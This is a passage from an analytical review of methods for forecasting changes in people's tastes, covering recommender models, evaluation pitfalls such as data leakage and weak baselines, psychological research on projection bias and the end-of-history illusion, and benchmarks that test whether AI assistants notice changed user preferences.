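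With 30 factors, each person's matrix has 900 entries, which the method has to estimate from only four observed changes. A penalty keeps most entries at their starting values. Lo and colleagues print five factors for each of three people, and every forecast equals the latest value plus the average of the four past changes, to within rounding, as in a random walk with drift. For these people at least, the matrix contributed nothing, and the forecasts just continued each factor's average past change.

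For one of the three, a Ciao customer, the first factor stayed at 0.459 for four periods and then rose to 0.551. The method forecast 0.574. About four fifths of the difference between this forecast and the static estimate came from updating to the customer's present taste, and one fifth came from extrapolating. The tests compared the method only with static factorisation, so they don't show whether the extrapolation helped. The other four printed factors and the predicted ratings of all five test products also rose, so the customer may simply have started giving higher ratings.

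### Learning where other people went next

A transition rule shared by everyone can use far more data than a separate rule for each person. *Where To Next?* (Sanna Passino, Maystre and colleagues, 2021) presents the Preference Transition Model, developed at Spotify, which learns which genres people play in one period after playing others in earlier periods. Most recommenders instead learn which genres people like at the same time.

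Let $\pi_t$ be the shares of a person's listening that go to each genre in quarter $t$. The model first computes a running average, then multiplies it by a matrix $A$:

$$\tilde\pi_t = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\pi_{t-1} + \gamma\,\pi_t, \qquad \hat\pi_{t+1} = \tilde\pi_t A$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much the latest quarter counts, and was 0.36 for the Spotify data. The matrix $A$ works like a Markov chain's transition table, with genres in place of albums and quarters in place of plays. The researchers first chose $\gamma$ by assuming that nobody moves between genres, then fitted $A$ to everyone's histories.

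Consider only jazz and choral music, with made-up values for $A$.

| From | To jazz | To choral |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Choral | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In July all of Ruth's listening in these two genres is jazz, so her running average is (1, 0) and the forecast is (0.90, 0.10). As with the Markov chain, the 10% for choral music comes entirely from other listeners' data. Any trend fitted to Ruth's own choral listening would be a flat line at zero.

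Suppose five sixths of this listening is choral in the autumn, after she has joined the choir. Her running average becomes 0.64 × (1, 0) + 0.36 × (1/6, 5/6) = (0.70, 0.30), so the forecast for choral music in the next quarter is (0.70 × 0.10) + (0.30 × 0.95) = 35.5%. Repeating the latest quarter would give 83%, which is much closer to the truth if she stays in the choir. The running average limits the effect of one odd quarter, but this also makes the forecast slow to reflect a real change in taste.

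Like the chain, the model gives the same forecast to everyone with Ruth's mix of genres, which affects its score. Suppose one jazz listener in ten switches entirely to choral music and the others stay with jazz. A forecast of 10% choral music for each listener is right on average, but it misses nine people by 10 points and one by 90, an average of 18 points. A persistence forecast misses one person by 100 points and the rest by nothing, an average of 10. Scoring by the average miss can therefore favour a model that ignores such moves.

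### The Preference Transition Model's results

Sanna Passino and colleagues fitted the model to 18 quarters of listening data from 10,000 British Spotify users, covering 4,430 genres, with the last quarter held back as a test. In the table, total variation is the share of listening that a forecast puts in the wrong genres. Of the other two scores, one measures how well a model ranks rising genres above falling ones, and the other measures how well it ranks genres a person played for the first time above those the person still had not played. For both, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

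| Forecast | Total variation | Rise or fall | First-time genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transition Model | 0.378 | 0.698 | 0.889 |
| Previous quarter | 0.389 | 0.581 | – |
| Matrix factorisation of average listening | 0.509 | 0.646 | 0.853 |

The model's total variation was only 3% lower than that of repeating the previous quarter. Some of this gain may come from the running average, because the study didn't report results for a version with the same average but no transitions. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the model improved on persistence by more (0.549 against 0.584), but matrix factorisation did better still, at 0.542.

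For rises and falls, the "previous quarter" rule extrapolates the trend by predicting that a genre that has just risen will rise again. It does only slightly better than chance. Matrix factorisation does better, although it does not model direction and only compares the latest quarter with an estimate based on the whole period. Many of the changes it predicts correctly are probably returns to normal after an unusual quarter.

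The first-time genres provide the best evidence that other people's paths help. Persistence and trends forecast zero for all of these genres, so they can't rank them. Matrix factorisation can, because it uses information about which genres tend to go together. The transition model scored higher still, 0.889 to 0.853, which suggests that the order in which people take up genres also helps with forecasting. But on a smaller set of listeners from the music site Last.fm, a model that assumes each person's factors follow a random walk scored best, with 0.676 against the transition model's 0.655.

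A model that ranks genres well can also be wrong about most of the ones it ranks highest. The Spotify model scored 0.039 out of 1 on a measure that reflects how many of the top-ranked genres people took up. The score is low because most people never play most of the 4,430 genres.

The matrix also shows which way people tend to move. The weight from jamgrass to jam bands was 0.87, but the weight in the other direction was 0.0014. Sanna Passino and colleagues note that many of the most lopsided pairs consist of a broad genre and a narrower one within it, such as chanson and vintage chanson. People who listen to the narrow genre often play the broad one next, which doesn't necessarily mean that their taste has developed. Other paths look more like development. For example, the most likely route from classical music to more recent genres passes through the late Romantic era.

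Applying the matrix repeatedly extends the forecast to later quarters, as with the Markov chain. *From Tokens to Behaviors* (2026) presents TraGR, a system that forecasts a person's next several items in order. After each prediction, TraGR updates its summary of the person using the predicted item and the probabilities it gave to the alternatives. An early mistake can therefore affect all later predictions. Part of the training uses sequences that TraGR generated itself, and rewards or penalizes early predictions according to the accuracy of later ones.

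### Stages of expertise

People can follow the same path at different times and speeds. McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, model this with five levels of experience. Each level $e$ has its own version of the matrix factorisation formula:

$$\hat r_{ui} = \alpha(e) + \beta_u(e) + \beta_i(e) + \gamma_u(e)^{\top}\gamma_i(e)$$

The four terms have the same meanings as before, but their values can differ from level to level. The model assigns each of a person's ratings to a level, which can stay the same or rise over time but never fall. Fitting alternates between finding the best formulas for the current levels and finding the best sequence of levels for each person. A penalty keeps neighbouring levels similar. Someone who joined in 2003 and someone who joined in 2010 can then inform each other's predictions, because the model compares them at the same level instead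 of on the same date.

McAuley and Leskovec used 15 million reviews of beer, wine, food and films. On people's most recent reviews, their model's mean squared error was on average 14% lower than that of static factorisation and 10% lower than that of a model in which everyone changes level on the same dates. On the beer site RateBeer, beginners rated almost all lagers higher than experts did, and experts rated almost all strong ales higher, by up to half a star. Experts mostly agreed with beginners about which products were good, but gave more extreme ratings.

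In principle, such a model can predict a taste before a person shows any sign of it. If experts rate a strong ale half a star higher than beginners do, the model implies that a beginner's rating will rise by about that much by the time they reach the top level. The published tests don't check this kind of prediction. Each test rating is assigned the level of the person's nearest known rating in time, so predictions for the most recent reviews assume that the person's level persists.

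The path may also describe only some of today's beginners. McAuley and Leskovec found that people who gained experience slowly were more likely to leave the sites, so the top level reflects the tastes of people who stayed. A beginner who is about to lose interest in beer may never come to like strong ales.

### Genres that come back

In *Modeling Musical Genre Trajectories through Pathlet Learning*, Marey, Laclau and colleagues (2025) look for paths longer than a single transition. They used 17 months of listening by 2,000 people on the streaming service Deezer. For each person and genre, they recorded which other genres the person played just before or after it in each month. They then replaced the names of those other genres with their ranks in the person's own listening, and searched for pathlets, which are short sequences that recur across many people.

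The pathlet forecast starts from persistence. One classifier uses the pathlets to predict which genres will appear in the next month, and another predicts which will disappear. The forecast then sets each disappearing genre to zero and each appearing genre to the person's past average for it. On the Deezer data, this lowered total variation from 0.366 to 0.348 and raised the score for identifying newly appearing genres from 0.660 to 0.827.

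The results on 200 Last.fm listeners are harder to interpret because total variation got worse, from 0.491 to 0.506, while the score for new genres rose to a nearly perfect 0.999. Marey and colleagues also tried to reproduce the Preference Transition Model, but left it out of the comparison because their version performed unexpectedly poorly and the original code had not been released. The two approaches have therefore still not been tested directly against each other. The Deezer and Last.fm logs also include music that the services recommended, so the recommenders may have produced some of the recurring paths.

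A genre is a candidate for appearing only if the person has played it before and then stopped. The classifier learns from other people which lapsed interests tend to revive, which can help a service bring back an old favourite at the right time. Choral music would not have been a candidate for Ruth in July, because she had never played any.

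## Testing whether a forecast anticipates change or repeats the past

Whether a test can distinguish a forecast that anticipates change from one that only estimates present taste well depends on how researchers divide the log of past choices, which simple forecasts they compare against, and whose choices they score.

### Splitting the log by date

Researchers usually test a next-item model by holding out each person's last choice and training on everything else, a method called leave-one-out. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 75 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 77.3% used some version of it. The training data can include choices that other people made after the held-out one, which is the same flaw Wu and colleagues found in the Netflix test.

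Consider a log of three listeners, with each one's last choice in bold.

| Listener | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Jazz, then **choral** | – | – |
| Una | Jazz | Choral, then **choral** | – |
| Vera | Jazz | Jazz | Choral, then **folk** |

With leave-one-out, the model trains on everything except the bold entries. It can learn from Una's summer entries and Vera's autumn entries that jazz listeners go on to choral music, so it predicts Tom's choral album in the spring. That prediction relies on later changes, because nobody in the log had yet made that move. If the researchers instead cut everyone's log on one date, just before Tom's choral album, the training data contain only jazz and the model has no basis for the prediction.

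In *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how much it matters when models are trained on data from after the choices they are tested on. Using ten years of data from MovieLens, Yelp and two Amazon categories, they tested four models on people whose last choice fell in a particular year, such as the fifth. They first trained each model on data up to the end of that year, then added the later years one at a time. With later data, all four models recommended items that nobody had yet rated at the time of the test. After four extra years of Amazon music data, such items made up 12% of SASRec's recommendations.

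Suggestions of that kind can never be right, so they lower a model's score, but other leaked information can raise it. For people tested in the fifth year, adding later data changed the hit rate by between −38% and +66%, depending on the model and dataset. It also changed which model looked best. On MovieLens, LightGCN came last of the four models without later data, second with one extra year and last again with two. Some of these changes may come from having more data of any kind, since the Amazon music training set grew sixfold, but a real forecaster could not have had the extra data.

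Gusak and colleagues tested how closely different data splits agree when ranking models. They trained many versions of three next-item models on eight datasets and ranked them with a realistic test, which splits the log by date and has the model predict each later choice in turn. The leave-one-out ranking had an average Kendall correlation of 0.71 with the realistic one, so it reversed the order of roughly one pair of versions in seven. Splitting by date and testing one random later choice per person gave a correlation of 0.91, or about one reversed pair in 22. But when they compared only the best version of each model, leave-one-out gave much the same ranking as the realistic test. Leave-one-out may therefore be good enough for choosing a model, but it can't show that the model anticipated anything.

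Even the realistic test is too easy to show whether a model anticipates change, because the model sees each choice a person makes after the cut-off before predicting the next one. If Ruth plays her first choral album on Monday, the model can use it to predict the one she plays on Tuesday. A test of anticipation has to end both the training data and Ruth's history at the cut-off.

Studies of changing tastes have often not even split everyone's data at one common date. *Recommender Systems and Time Context* (Campos Soto, 2013) reviewed 57 papers on recommenders that use time and found that only 22 kept every test rating later than all the training ratings. *Temporal Models in Recommender Systems* (Campos Soto, 2011) did split by date, and some methods did no better with time information than without it, especially at predicting ratings. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender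 Systems* (2026) reports that studies of next-item models now commonly split data in time order. But a time-ordered split doesn't always use one date for everyone. Leave-one-out, for example, only puts each person's own choices in order.

### Skill over a simple baseline

Once the dates are right, the model needs a simple forecast to beat. A skill score gives the share of the simple forecast's error that the model removes:

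$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Suppose a service forecasts in July how much of each person's October listening will be jazz. If a persistence forecast misses by 10 percentage points on average and the model misses by 8, the model's skill is 1 − 8/10 = 20%. A skill of zero means the model is no more accurate than persistence, and a negative skill means it is less accurate.

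A model's skill score depends heavily on the baseline. On the Spotify data, the Preference Transition Model has a skill of 26% against matrix factorisation of people's average listening, but only 3% against repeating the previous quarter. From the first comparison alone, a reader might think the model predicts a lot of change.

Where people buy the same things repeatedly, a natural baseline is personal frequency, which predicts that a person will choose whatever they have chosen most often. Li, Jullien and colleagues (2021) used it in *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check* to re-examine seven published methods for predicting a shopper's next basket of groceries. Their baseline fills ten slots with the person's most frequent purchases and any remaining slots with the shop's bestsellers. Recall is the share of the next basket that appears among the ten suggestions, and the error in the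 skill score is the share that doesn't.

| Grocery data | Baseline's recall | Best method's recall | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaFeng | 12.1% | 15.3% | 3.6% |
| Dunnhumby | 23.6% | 24.3% | 0.9% |
| Instacart | 32.7% | 36.0% | 4.9% |

These figures slightly understate the methods' skill, since ten suggestions can't cover a basket of fifteen items, but the gains are still small. No method was best on all three datasets. The original tests of three of the five neural networks had compared them only with a list of bestsellers, the same for everybody. On Instacart, those three had a recall of 7% to 12%, compared with 32.7% from counting what each person usually buys.

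### Repeats and new items

An overall score also combines two tasks of very different difficulty, predicting repeat purchases and predicting new ones. About 60% of a typical final Instacart basket consisted of items the shopper had bought before, compared with 41% for Dunnhumby and 19% for TaFeng. Li and colleagues therefore scored repeated and new items separately. Four methods, including the most accurate ones, favoured repeats, and repeats accounted for over 97% of their overall performance on Instacart and Dunnhumby.

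The next table shows how many of the repeated and new items appeared in a list of twenty suggestions. DNNTSP is the neural network that did best overall on TaFeng. The last column gives the best result from the three networks that put mostly new items in their lists.

| Grocery data | Repeats found by DNNTSP | New items found by DNNTSP | New items found by bestseller list | New items found by best of three networks |
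|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaFeng | 68% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 12.3% |
| Dunnhumby | 78% | 1.8% | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| Instacart | 73% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

DNNTSP finds few new items partly because it fills most of its slots with repeats, which is a sensible way to raise an overall score. The last two columns offer a fairer comparison because all of their lists consist mostly of new items. The networks had learned something about what people would buy for the first time on TaFeng and Dunnhumby, but they did no better than the bestseller list on Instacart.

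Li and colleagues divided their data by person instead of by date, so even these results may have benefited from other shoppers' later purchases. They recommended treating repeat purchases and new items as separate problems, and later work such as *Are We Really Achieving Better Beyond-Accuracy Performance in Next Basket Recommendation?* (2024) describes how to do this.

A new item needn't reflect a new taste, however. If Ruth already listens to jazz, a jazz album she has never heard is new to her log but fits her history. Her first choral album would be a better test, so researchers who want to measure anticipation should look for genres or categories that are new to the person. They should also check that the interest lasts, because Ruth might play one choral album out of curiosity and never play another.

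### People who changed and people who didn't

Even when new items are scored separately, the score is still an average over everyone, and most people may have changed very little. For example, suppose that 30 of 1,000 listeners reach a turning point after the cut-off. If a persistence forecast misses by 5 points for each of the 970 steady listeners and by 50 points for each of the other 30, its average error is 6.35. A model that lowers the error to 4 points for the steady listeners, but doesn't change it for the other 30, has an average error of 5.38. Its skill relative to persistence is 15% overall but zero for the listeners who reached a turning point.

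Bae took a step towards separating these groups by sorting about 99,000 Amazon shoppers by how much they changed. MEMOIR's drift score combines three measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and then averaged:

- category divergence, which is how much the mix of product categories differs from one month to the next, using the same Jensen–Shannon formula as the Danish library study;
- rating variance, which is how much the person's average rating varies between months;
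- novelty rate, which is the share of each month's products that the person had not reviewed or bought before.

The high-drift group is the quarter of shoppers with the highest scores, and the low-drift group is the quarter with the lowest. The table gives ranking accuracy, which is higher when the right product is nearer the top of a list of ten. UniSRec, the strongest baseline, is a next-item model that represents products by their text descriptions.

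| Shoppers | SASRec | UniSRec | MEMOIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| High drift | 0.0623 | 0.0612 | 0.0653 |
| Middle half | 0.0565 | 0.0610 | 0.0578 |
| Low drift | 0.0478 | 0.0703 | 0.0714 |

Overall, MEMOIR and UniSRec are nearly tied, at 0.0643 and 0.0641. MEMOIR scores higher among high-drift and low-drift shoppers but lower among the middle half. UniSRec has the higher plain hit rate in all three groups.

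Bae suggests that MEMOIR may suit people whose tastes move in a consistent direction. High-drift shoppers might be in transition and low-drift shoppers might be moving slowly but steadily, while those with moderate drift might go back and forth. Bae acknowledges that this is a hypothesis. Removing the direction penalty made no practical difference overall, but Bae did not repeat that experiment for each group. The penalty might help high- and low-drift shoppers and hurt the moderate group, with the effects cancelling out in the average, or it might have no effect on any group.

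The drift score can't settle the question because it doesn't measure the direction of change. A shopper who alternates every month between headphones and shoes gets the highest possible category divergence, even though their tastes aren't moving in any direction. Chance also raises the score. Suppose someone likes five categories equally and buys one product a month. Two successive months will have different categories 80% of the time, so the average divergence is 0.8 even though the person's taste never changes. The average among Bae's shoppers was 0.795. Their novelty rates are also hard to interpret, because the typical shopper's products were all new every month, as one would expect when people don't need to buy the same product again.

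The comparison with SASRec is harder to reconcile with the idea that MEMOIR works by modelling change, because most of MEMOIR's advantage comes from the shoppers whose tastes changed least. MEMOIR beats SASRec by 49% among low-drift shoppers, 2% in the middle half and 5% among high-drift shoppers.

To identify turning points, researchers would have to compare each person's choices before and after the cut-off, since someone who changed a lot last year may be settled now. For example, they could decide in advance that a listener has reached a turning point if a genre absent from the previous year's log makes up at least a fifth of their plays in each of the next three months. They would still need to check for seasonal effects, shared accounts and other causes.

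But if the test scored only those people, a model that predicted dramatic changes for everyone would do well, because persistence is bound to fail in that group. The test therefore also has to count how often the model predicts a turning point for someone who doesn't reach one.

### Longer horizons

Many next-item tests only test predictions moments ahead. In the data that Gusak and colleagues used, the median gap between consecutive choices was 11 seconds for a large MovieLens dataset, 14 seconds for the music service Zvuk and about a minute for the shopping data from Diginetica. Only the review sites had typical gaps of a day or more, such as four days for Amazon beauty products. A model that predicts a choice 11 seconds ahead may have learned which films people often rate together in one sitting. Shuffling the histories can show whether the model uses their order, but not whether it can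 predict a change of taste.

A longer test would freeze the model and the histories on one date, then measure skill after a week, a month, six months and a year. Scheidt and Beel (2021), in *Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, point out that a single score for the whole period doesn't show whether an algorithm got better or worse over time. Separate scores can also help distinguish a model that anticipates change from one that only estimates present taste well. The use of a good estimate of present taste should be greatest at first, and its advantage over persistence should fade as people change, while a model that anticipates those changes should keep its advantage for longer.

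Models go out of date quickly on some data. For Amazon beauty products, Gusak and colleagues first trained SASRec without about two months of data before the cut-off, which they had reserved for tuning. Adding those months raised its ranking accuracy on later choices from 0.022 to 0.040. They attribute the gain to shifts in preferences and to the additional data, though new products may also have contributed. Retraining like this only updates a persistence forecast.

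Long tests also lose people. Campos Soto split a MovieLens dataset of 6,040 members at a date about 14 months after it began and required each person to have ratings in the training, tuning and test periods, which only 504 did. The results for later months therefore cover an unusually loyal minority, whose tastes may be steadier than those of the people who left. Researchers should at least compare the same people at every forecast horizon, so that a change in the score doesn't just reflect who stayed.

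### How well people agree with themselves

No forecast can be perfect if people would choose differently when offered the same options again. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) measured this for an AI research assistant that writes reports on scientific questions. Before writing, the assistant proposed about eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the user picked the ones they wanted. Nineteen computer scientists made 8,103 such decisions in the main study. Five months later, 18 of them each returned to four of their old questions and chose again.

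The researchers measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted choices that were right with the share of actual choices that were predicted. They calculated it separately for accepted and rejected actions and averaged the two. Random guessing scores about 0.50 and perfect agreement scores 1. People's new choices matched their old ones with an F1 of 0.672. GPT-5, which had examples of each person's past selections, predicted those old choices with an F1 of 0.664.

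GPT-5 still had room to improve, even though its average was close to the limit. Participants varied widely in consistency, with one person's earlier and later choices matching at 0.945 and another's at 0.434. GPT-5 predicted the less consistent participants' choices better than their own later choices did, but it struggled to predict some of the most consistent people. With only 18 people and 72 questions, all from computer science, a difference of 0.008 means very little.

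Self-agreement isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy either. Suppose people have a stable preference about each action but choose against it 10% of the time, through haste or inattention. Their choices on two occasions will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that knew their real preference would predict each choice correctly 90% of the time, which is more accurate than using their choice on one occasion to predict the other.

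Some of the disagreement reflected real changes in what people wanted. One participant had originally asked for a particular interpretation of why language models make things up, but five months later was "interested in solutions, not new insights". Another had wanted fall detection defined for an audience, but rejected the definition when reading the report alone. The researchers would have needed people to repeat some choices after a few days, as well as after five months, to separate such changes from carelessness. The difference between the two rates of agreement would estimate how much people had changed.

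The comparison also does not test whether GPT-5 can anticipate change, because Balepur and colleagues scored it on the original choices and did not ask it to predict which ones people would change.

### What would count as anticipation

Suppose in July a music service has 10,000 listeners who have never played choral music. It lists the 300 it considers most likely to start by October, and stores the list where nobody can alter it. By October, 300 of the 10,000 have started, and they are still playing choral music the following spring. A random list of 300 listeners would include about nine of them. If the service's list includes 60, the service has anticipated changes of taste, although it missed 240 people who started and named 240 who didn't.

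Persistence and trend extrapolation can't produce such a list, because every listener's choral share was zero. The model must also have been trained only on data recorded before the forecast. The service would have to check that the 60 weren't just sharing an account with a new housemate or playing carols in December. It would also have to avoid promoting choral music to the people on its list, since that could cause the change it predicted, and repeat the test with other genres and years, because one success might be luck.

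None of the published tests described so far, from timeSVD++ to MEMOIR, has this form. LATTE's test covered only the next review and did not score turning points separately. The Preference Transition Model's ranking of first-time genres came closest, but it covered a single quarter, so it can't distinguish people who acquired a lasting taste from those who tried a genre once.

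## Life events, and how well people and AI assistants foresee changed preferences

In July, nothing in Ruth's listening log suggests that she will turn to choral music, but her calendar may already contain a choir audition. An event outside the record of a person's choices can change their tastes, and someone who knows about the event might foresee the change. In this case, that could be Ruth herself or an AI assistant that has talked with her for months. Psychologists have studied how well people foresee changes in their own tastes by asking them about their past, present and future preferences. AI researchers have begun to use simulated conversations to study how well assistants foresee such changes.

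### Ratings before and after a planned event

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. They completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart. In each survey, participants rated the same 52 preferences on a seven-point scale and forecast how they would rate them in every remaining survey. Some preferences were concrete, such as a liking for spicy food, while others were closer to values, such as the importance of making personal sacrifices to help others.

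In every survey, participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks. They chose six preferences it might affect and rated those as well, which brought the dataset to 83,024 ratings. Two weeks later they reported whether the event had happened and rated the six preferences again. In 470 cases the event had happened or was under way, and the participant had rated all six preferences both times.

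Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, for example from 2 to 5. By this standard, 17.5% of the events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). This percentage depends heavily on how far a rating must move to count.

| Smallest move counted | Events after which two to five ratings moved that far |
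|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

These percentages don't show how often an event caused a change, because ratings also move for no lasting reason. The computer scientists in the DRACULA study, for example, often chose differently when they saw the same options again. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points or more through mood or carelessness, about 18% of events would meet the standard without having affected anyone. Events that met it had 2.61 large moves on average, compared with about 2.2 under this assumption, so the actual moves were somewhat more clustered. But a participant who rushed through one survey would also produce a cluster.

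The events that participants delayed or cancelled form a natural comparison group in the dataset. Li and colleagues left these events out of their estimate, which was meant to set a realistic rate of change for a simulator. If ratings changed as much after a cancelled trip as after a completed one, the trips themselves probably had little effect. This comparison would be much better than none, though a cancellation can be upsetting and may have causes that also affect people's tastes.

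The sample is also unusual. All but one of the participants were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. People who rate things for a living may answer more consistently than most, or may simply complete surveys faster. Participants reported on events they had planned, which leaves out most illnesses, bereavements and lost jobs.

### Projection bias

People who shop for food when they are hungry tend to buy too much, as if they would be just as hungry all week. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin describe a general tendency of this kind. People understand which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. In the simplest version of their model,

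$$\tilde u(c, s' \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s') + \alpha\,u(c,s)$$

Here $u(c,s')$ is how much a person will like something, $c$, in a future state $s'$, and $u(c,s)$ is how much they would like it in their present state $s$. The prediction $\tilde u$ blends the two. If $\alpha$ is 0, the prediction is correct, and if $\alpha$ is 1, it is a persistence forecast.

Suppose Ruth is expecting a baby. She rates quiet evenings 3 out of 7 now and will rate them 6 a year from now. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, she predicts 4.5, so she correctly expects to like them more but predicts only half the increase.

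Li and colleagues point out that their participants' forecasts can be used to test directly for projection bias. If people have this bias, their forecast ratings should change less than their actual ratings. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

A flat forecast isn't necessarily biased. Someone who has no idea whether their liking for crowds will rise or fall should forecast no change, for the same reason that the best forecast of a random walk is its current value. Noise also makes actual ratings more jagged than a sensible forecast. A better test of bias than flatness would take all the cases where people forecast a rise of one point and average the rises that followed. The average should be about one point if there is no bias, and about two if $\alpha$ is 0.5.

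### The end-of-history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people of all ages believe they have changed a lot in the past but will change little from now on. They studied more than 19,000 adults, most of them recruited through the website of a popular television show.

In the study most relevant to taste, 7,130 people aged 18 to 68 named their favourite type of music, food, holiday and hobby, and their best friend. Some then reported whether each answer would have been the same ten years earlier, and the others predicted whether it would be the same ten years later. The researchers compared the predictions of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older. A 30-year-old's prediction and a 40-year-old's memory, for example, both concern the decade from 30 to 40.

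The people making predictions expected fewer changes than the older people remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues also found a gap for values such as security and success (2,717 participants), and it too narrowed with age. For personality (7,519 participants), the gap was about the same size at every age.

A smaller study, of 170 people, measured the mistake in dollars. Some participants said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier play in the coming week. Some of the difference may be because people expected concert tickets to cost more in ten years.

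The same-or-different question about tastes can produce a gap between predicted and actual change even if everyone forecasts perfectly. Suppose each person's favourite type of music has a 40% chance of changing in ten years. Everyone's best single guess is "the same", which is right 60% of the time. Nobody then predicts a change, but 40% of people change, so a researcher who counts the answers will conclude that people underestimate change.

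Quoidbach and colleagues also tested whether people know their personality will change but don't like to guess how. They asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. People didn't have to guess the direction of change to answer, but they still expected less change than those ten years older reported. This result is good evidence for the illusion, though the question was about the whole person and the result might not hold for a taste in music.

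### Poor forecasts or poor memories

In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, Jarrett (2013) objected that the finding would be easier to believe with data on actual change, because participants may misremember their past selves. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their forecasts could still be accurate.

Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They took a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart, and calculated a correlation in which 1 means no change. The correlation was 0.52 for the change measured in that survey, 0.51 for the change their own participants remembered, and 0.65 for the change those participants predicted. The participants therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little.

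Measurement noise makes this less convincing. Two measurements ten years apart each contain random error, which lowers the correlation even for people who haven't changed. But when someone predicts their future personality minutes after rating their present one, the prediction largely copies the error in that rating. If repeating the survey's test within a few weeks gave a correlation of 0.8, correcting for the noise would raise 0.52 to 0.65, the same as for the predictions. People would then have predicted the amount of change accurately and remembered more change than there was. Quoidbach and colleagues did not make this correction.

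Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, measured all three kinds of change in the same people, following 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Participants predicted less change than they later remembered, by 0.18 standard deviations, which replicates the original gap. Predicted change was 0.72 standard deviations below measured change, and remembered change was 0.51 below it.

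Noise inflates measured change here too. Only the ten-item personality test did not fit the general pattern, and it was the more reliable of the two personality tests. Its results correlated at 0.92 when a separate group took it twice in two weeks, compared with 0.80 for the five-item test. A single exception could be chance, but we would expect it if noise accounted for much of the "actual" change.

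The more robust result, from Molouki and colleagues, is that people predicted more improvement than they went on to experience. In the first study, about half of the students had lower average personality scores a year later, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, though they had predicted a rise of nearly 4. Looking only at people who declined exaggerates the error, because nobody can foresee random noise, but the forecasts were also too optimistic when everyone was included. People therefore expect some improvement rather than no change, and largely leave out decline. Tastes may work differently, since a move from folk to jazz is neither an improvement nor a decline.

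People may also expect little change because they know that adults their age usually don't change much. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over ten years but expected no further change, which roughly matches how openness develops with age. This knowledge can't fully explain the results of Quoidbach and colleagues, because they compared forecasts and memories of the same decade of life.

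In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents thought personality traits were among those that change least. But in long-running surveys of 166,971 people, average personality changed about as much as characteristics such as income and life satisfaction, and often more. Both the beliefs and the averages concern whole populations, so they don't test whether someone can forecast their own future.

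*Does Self-Projection Have a Dominant Temporal Direction?* (2026), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), reports on 12 studies with more than 11,000 participants in nine countries. People felt more similar to their future selves than to equally distant past selves, and those who felt this more strongly expected less change. The asymmetry seems widespread, but feeling similar to one's future self doesn't show that a forecast is wrong.

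People probably underestimate how much they will change, but the size of the error is uncertain, and the evidence is weakest for tastes. If an assistant asked Ruth in July what she would enjoy in October, her answer would be useful for learning her plans but less reliable about how those plans would change her.

### HorizonBench

HorizonBench tests whether an AI model can work out that a user's preferences have changed. It consists of 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. Language models wrote six months of conversations with an assistant for each user, averaging about 4,300 turns. The simulator occasionally gives a user a life event, which has a 15% chance of changing their preferences. If it does, two to five connected preferences change together, and a short conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences.

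For example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. She later asks the assistant whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model must choose the reply that suits her best now from five options, one of which suits her old preference. About 59% of the questions involve a changed preference.

Li and colleagues tested 25 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the user's history. In effect, this removed the questions where the answer models usually choose was also the right one.

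All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the difference was small, with average scores of 25.1% and 27.9%. Most of the difficulty therefore has little to do with change. The outdated reply was still overrepresented among the models' errors. It accounted for 29.2% of errors on average and more than 25% for every model, whereas an even spread would give 25%.

However, this average combines very different rates for the three language models that wrote the histories. The outdated reply made up 38.2% of errors on questions written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those by Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote more than half of the questions. The tendency to fall back on old preferences may depend a lot on how o3 writes conversations. The length of the histories does not explain it, because the outdated reply made up 47.7% of errors in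 a separate test with shorter ones.

Searching the history for relevant passages made the results worse. A standard keyword search retrieved the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. A user talking about her promotion uses few of the words that appear in a later question about being liked, so a search for similar text has no basis for linking the promotion to the question, although a person who knew her might.

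### Inferring a change and reading about it

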